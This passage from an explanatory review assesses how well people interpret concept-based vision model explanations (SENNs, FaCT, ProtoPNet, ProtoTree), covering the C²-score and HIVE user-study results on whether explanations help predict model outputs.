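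The maps also seemed to help, raising ratings for early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The rating for one of these concepts, an upward-facing curve, rose by 2.5 points. This makes sense because ten photographs of different objects can share a curve that is hard to notice without a map.

The chart showing the effect of the maps includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without them. With 38 people divided among ten sets of questions, only about four rated each version of a concept. Some concepts would get a low average by chance, and these would tend to score higher when four other people rated them, even if the maps did nothing. Comparing all 200 concepts with and without maps would avoid this problem.

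If the maps do help, that matters for SENNs, because the 2018 method of showing a concept is the version without maps.

### An automatic score that agrees with the ratings

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also propose an automatic measure of consistency, the C²-score. It uses DINOv2, a separate vision model that represents matching parts of different objects in similar ways. For each image, the method averages DINOv2's representation over the pixels the concept highlights, giving more weight to the pixels that contribute most. It then compares these averages between images:

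consistency of concept k = sum over pairs of different images I and J of S(I) · S(J) · similarity(I, J)

S(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image I, so images that activate the concept strongly count for more. A concept that always highlights helmets is more consistent than one that highlights a helmet in one image and a tree in the next. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of a baseline that highlights random areas. In one network, FaCT's concepts averaged 0.37 and the B-cos channels 0.09.

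Parchami-Araghi and colleagues checked the score against people by comparing its ranking of the late-layer concepts with each participant's ranking. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 for 33 of them and above 0.7 for 20.

That is strong agreement for a measure that uses no human labels, though each correlation is based on few concepts. Each person rated about 23 items from the late layer, and with that many, a correlation below roughly 0.4 is hard to distinguish from chance. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues do not report the agreement for early-layer concepts, which people found harder to interpret without maps. They say a study designed specifically to test the score could provide further insight.

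Because the score agrees with the ratings, it can partly replace them. But both are higher when a concept highlights things that look alike, so neither measures what the concept means. A set of diagonal strokes would presumably score as consistent with DINOv2, but the score would not show whether the network was responding to the stroke or to the empty space beside it.

### Are people right about what a concept does?

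People can agree completely about a concept and still be wrong about the model, so testing their understanding requires comparing their judgments with what the network computes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for two prototype networks. They were ProtoPNet, the patch-matching network that Hoffmann and colleagues had fooled with added noise, and ProtoTree, which arranges patch comparisons in a decision tree, checking at each step whether a prototype is present.

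Participants looked at pairs of matched patches from images with no added noise and rated how similar the patches were. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's own similarity scores (0.06). Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either.

Participants answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on a simple example of a decision tree. With ProtoTree's real explanations, however, they could not reliably tell whether a prediction was right. So they could follow the tree's reasoning but not the visual comparisons it relied on. A SENN could fail in the same way, since its final sum is even simpler than a decision tree but depends on concepts that people have to interpret.

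*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the detailed ratings used in *HIVE* are unreliable, because people differ greatly when asked to put a number on something vague. Noisy ratings would weaken the correlation even if people and the network broadly agreed, so the figure of 0.06 may overstate their disagreement. People would find it easier to judge which of two patches is more similar to a prototype.

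A study that samples concepts at random can also miss the ones that matter most to the predictions. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted FaCT's concepts one by one, accuracy at one of the earlier layers collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small group of concepts that were active in every image. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent something like an average image, which would make them hard to interpret. Each layer has thousands of concepts, so a random sample of 100 would probably miss this group, and participants could rate the sample highly without having seen it.

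A SENN with five or twelve concepts is easier to test because participants could look at all of them. Researchers could ask participants to name each concept and then check the names by editing images, for example by removing the dash from a 7. None of the studies with people described here includes such a check.

### Can people use an explanation to predict the model?

Kim and colleagues come closest to answering this. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering the two prototype networks and two methods that produce heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence for each class from small patches of the image, and its heat maps show that evidence.

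In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class. For the two heat-map methods, participants also said which class they thought the model had chosen. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy in the last three columns.

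| Method, on bird photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class chosen, model right | Model's choice identified, model right | Model's choice identified, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – | – |

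With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Explanations made predictions seem credible whether or not the predictions were right. When the model was wrong, participants given GradCAM's explanations chose the correct class 26.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

BagNet is the most relevant case for a SENN, because its prediction is also a sum of contributions that the explanation displays. The model predicts the class with the most evidence, so participants only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore contain everything needed to work out the prediction, but in a form that people often cannot use. A SENN has an advantage because it has few concepts and can show their contributions as numbers instead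 of colours.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding, rating it 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing how well they had done. Yet they valued the explanations enough that, on average, they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one. Asking users whether they like or understand a SENN's explanations would therefore be a weak test of whether the explanations help.

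These results do not show whether numbers like relevance scores help. ProtoPNet multiplies each similarity score by a weight, much as a SENN multiplies activations by relevance scores, but Kim and colleagues left out both numbers after pilot studies led them to simplify the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* criticises them for hiding the similarity scores, because participants then see something quite different from how the network works. The objection is fair, though a full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes for each class, each with a source image, heat map, score and weight.

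The other studies did not ask participants to interpret relevance scores or contributions either. LCBM's weights vary with the image, as a SENN's relevance scores do, but its participants answered questions only about images that represent concepts. FaCT's participants also rated only images. The FaCT paper does show how contributions might explain a mistake. Its network classified a basketball photograph as volleyball, and the concepts that supported both classes included balls and jerseys. But the researchers interpreted this example themselves, as was also the case with the deer and the ship in 2018.

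None of the studies cited here tests whether a SENN's relevance scores help people predict its output. Such a test would need care, because participants who saw every activation and relevance score for every class could calculate the output without understanding any of the concepts.

Kim and colleagues mention a better design from another team, in which people see examples of a model's predictions with explanations and then predict its output for new images without explanations. For a SENN, one group could learn from the real relevance scores and another from each class's average scores, with both groups seeing the same concepts and activations. If the real scores give people useful information about individual images, the first group should predict better. If both groups did equally well, a fixed table of weights would have been just as useful to them.
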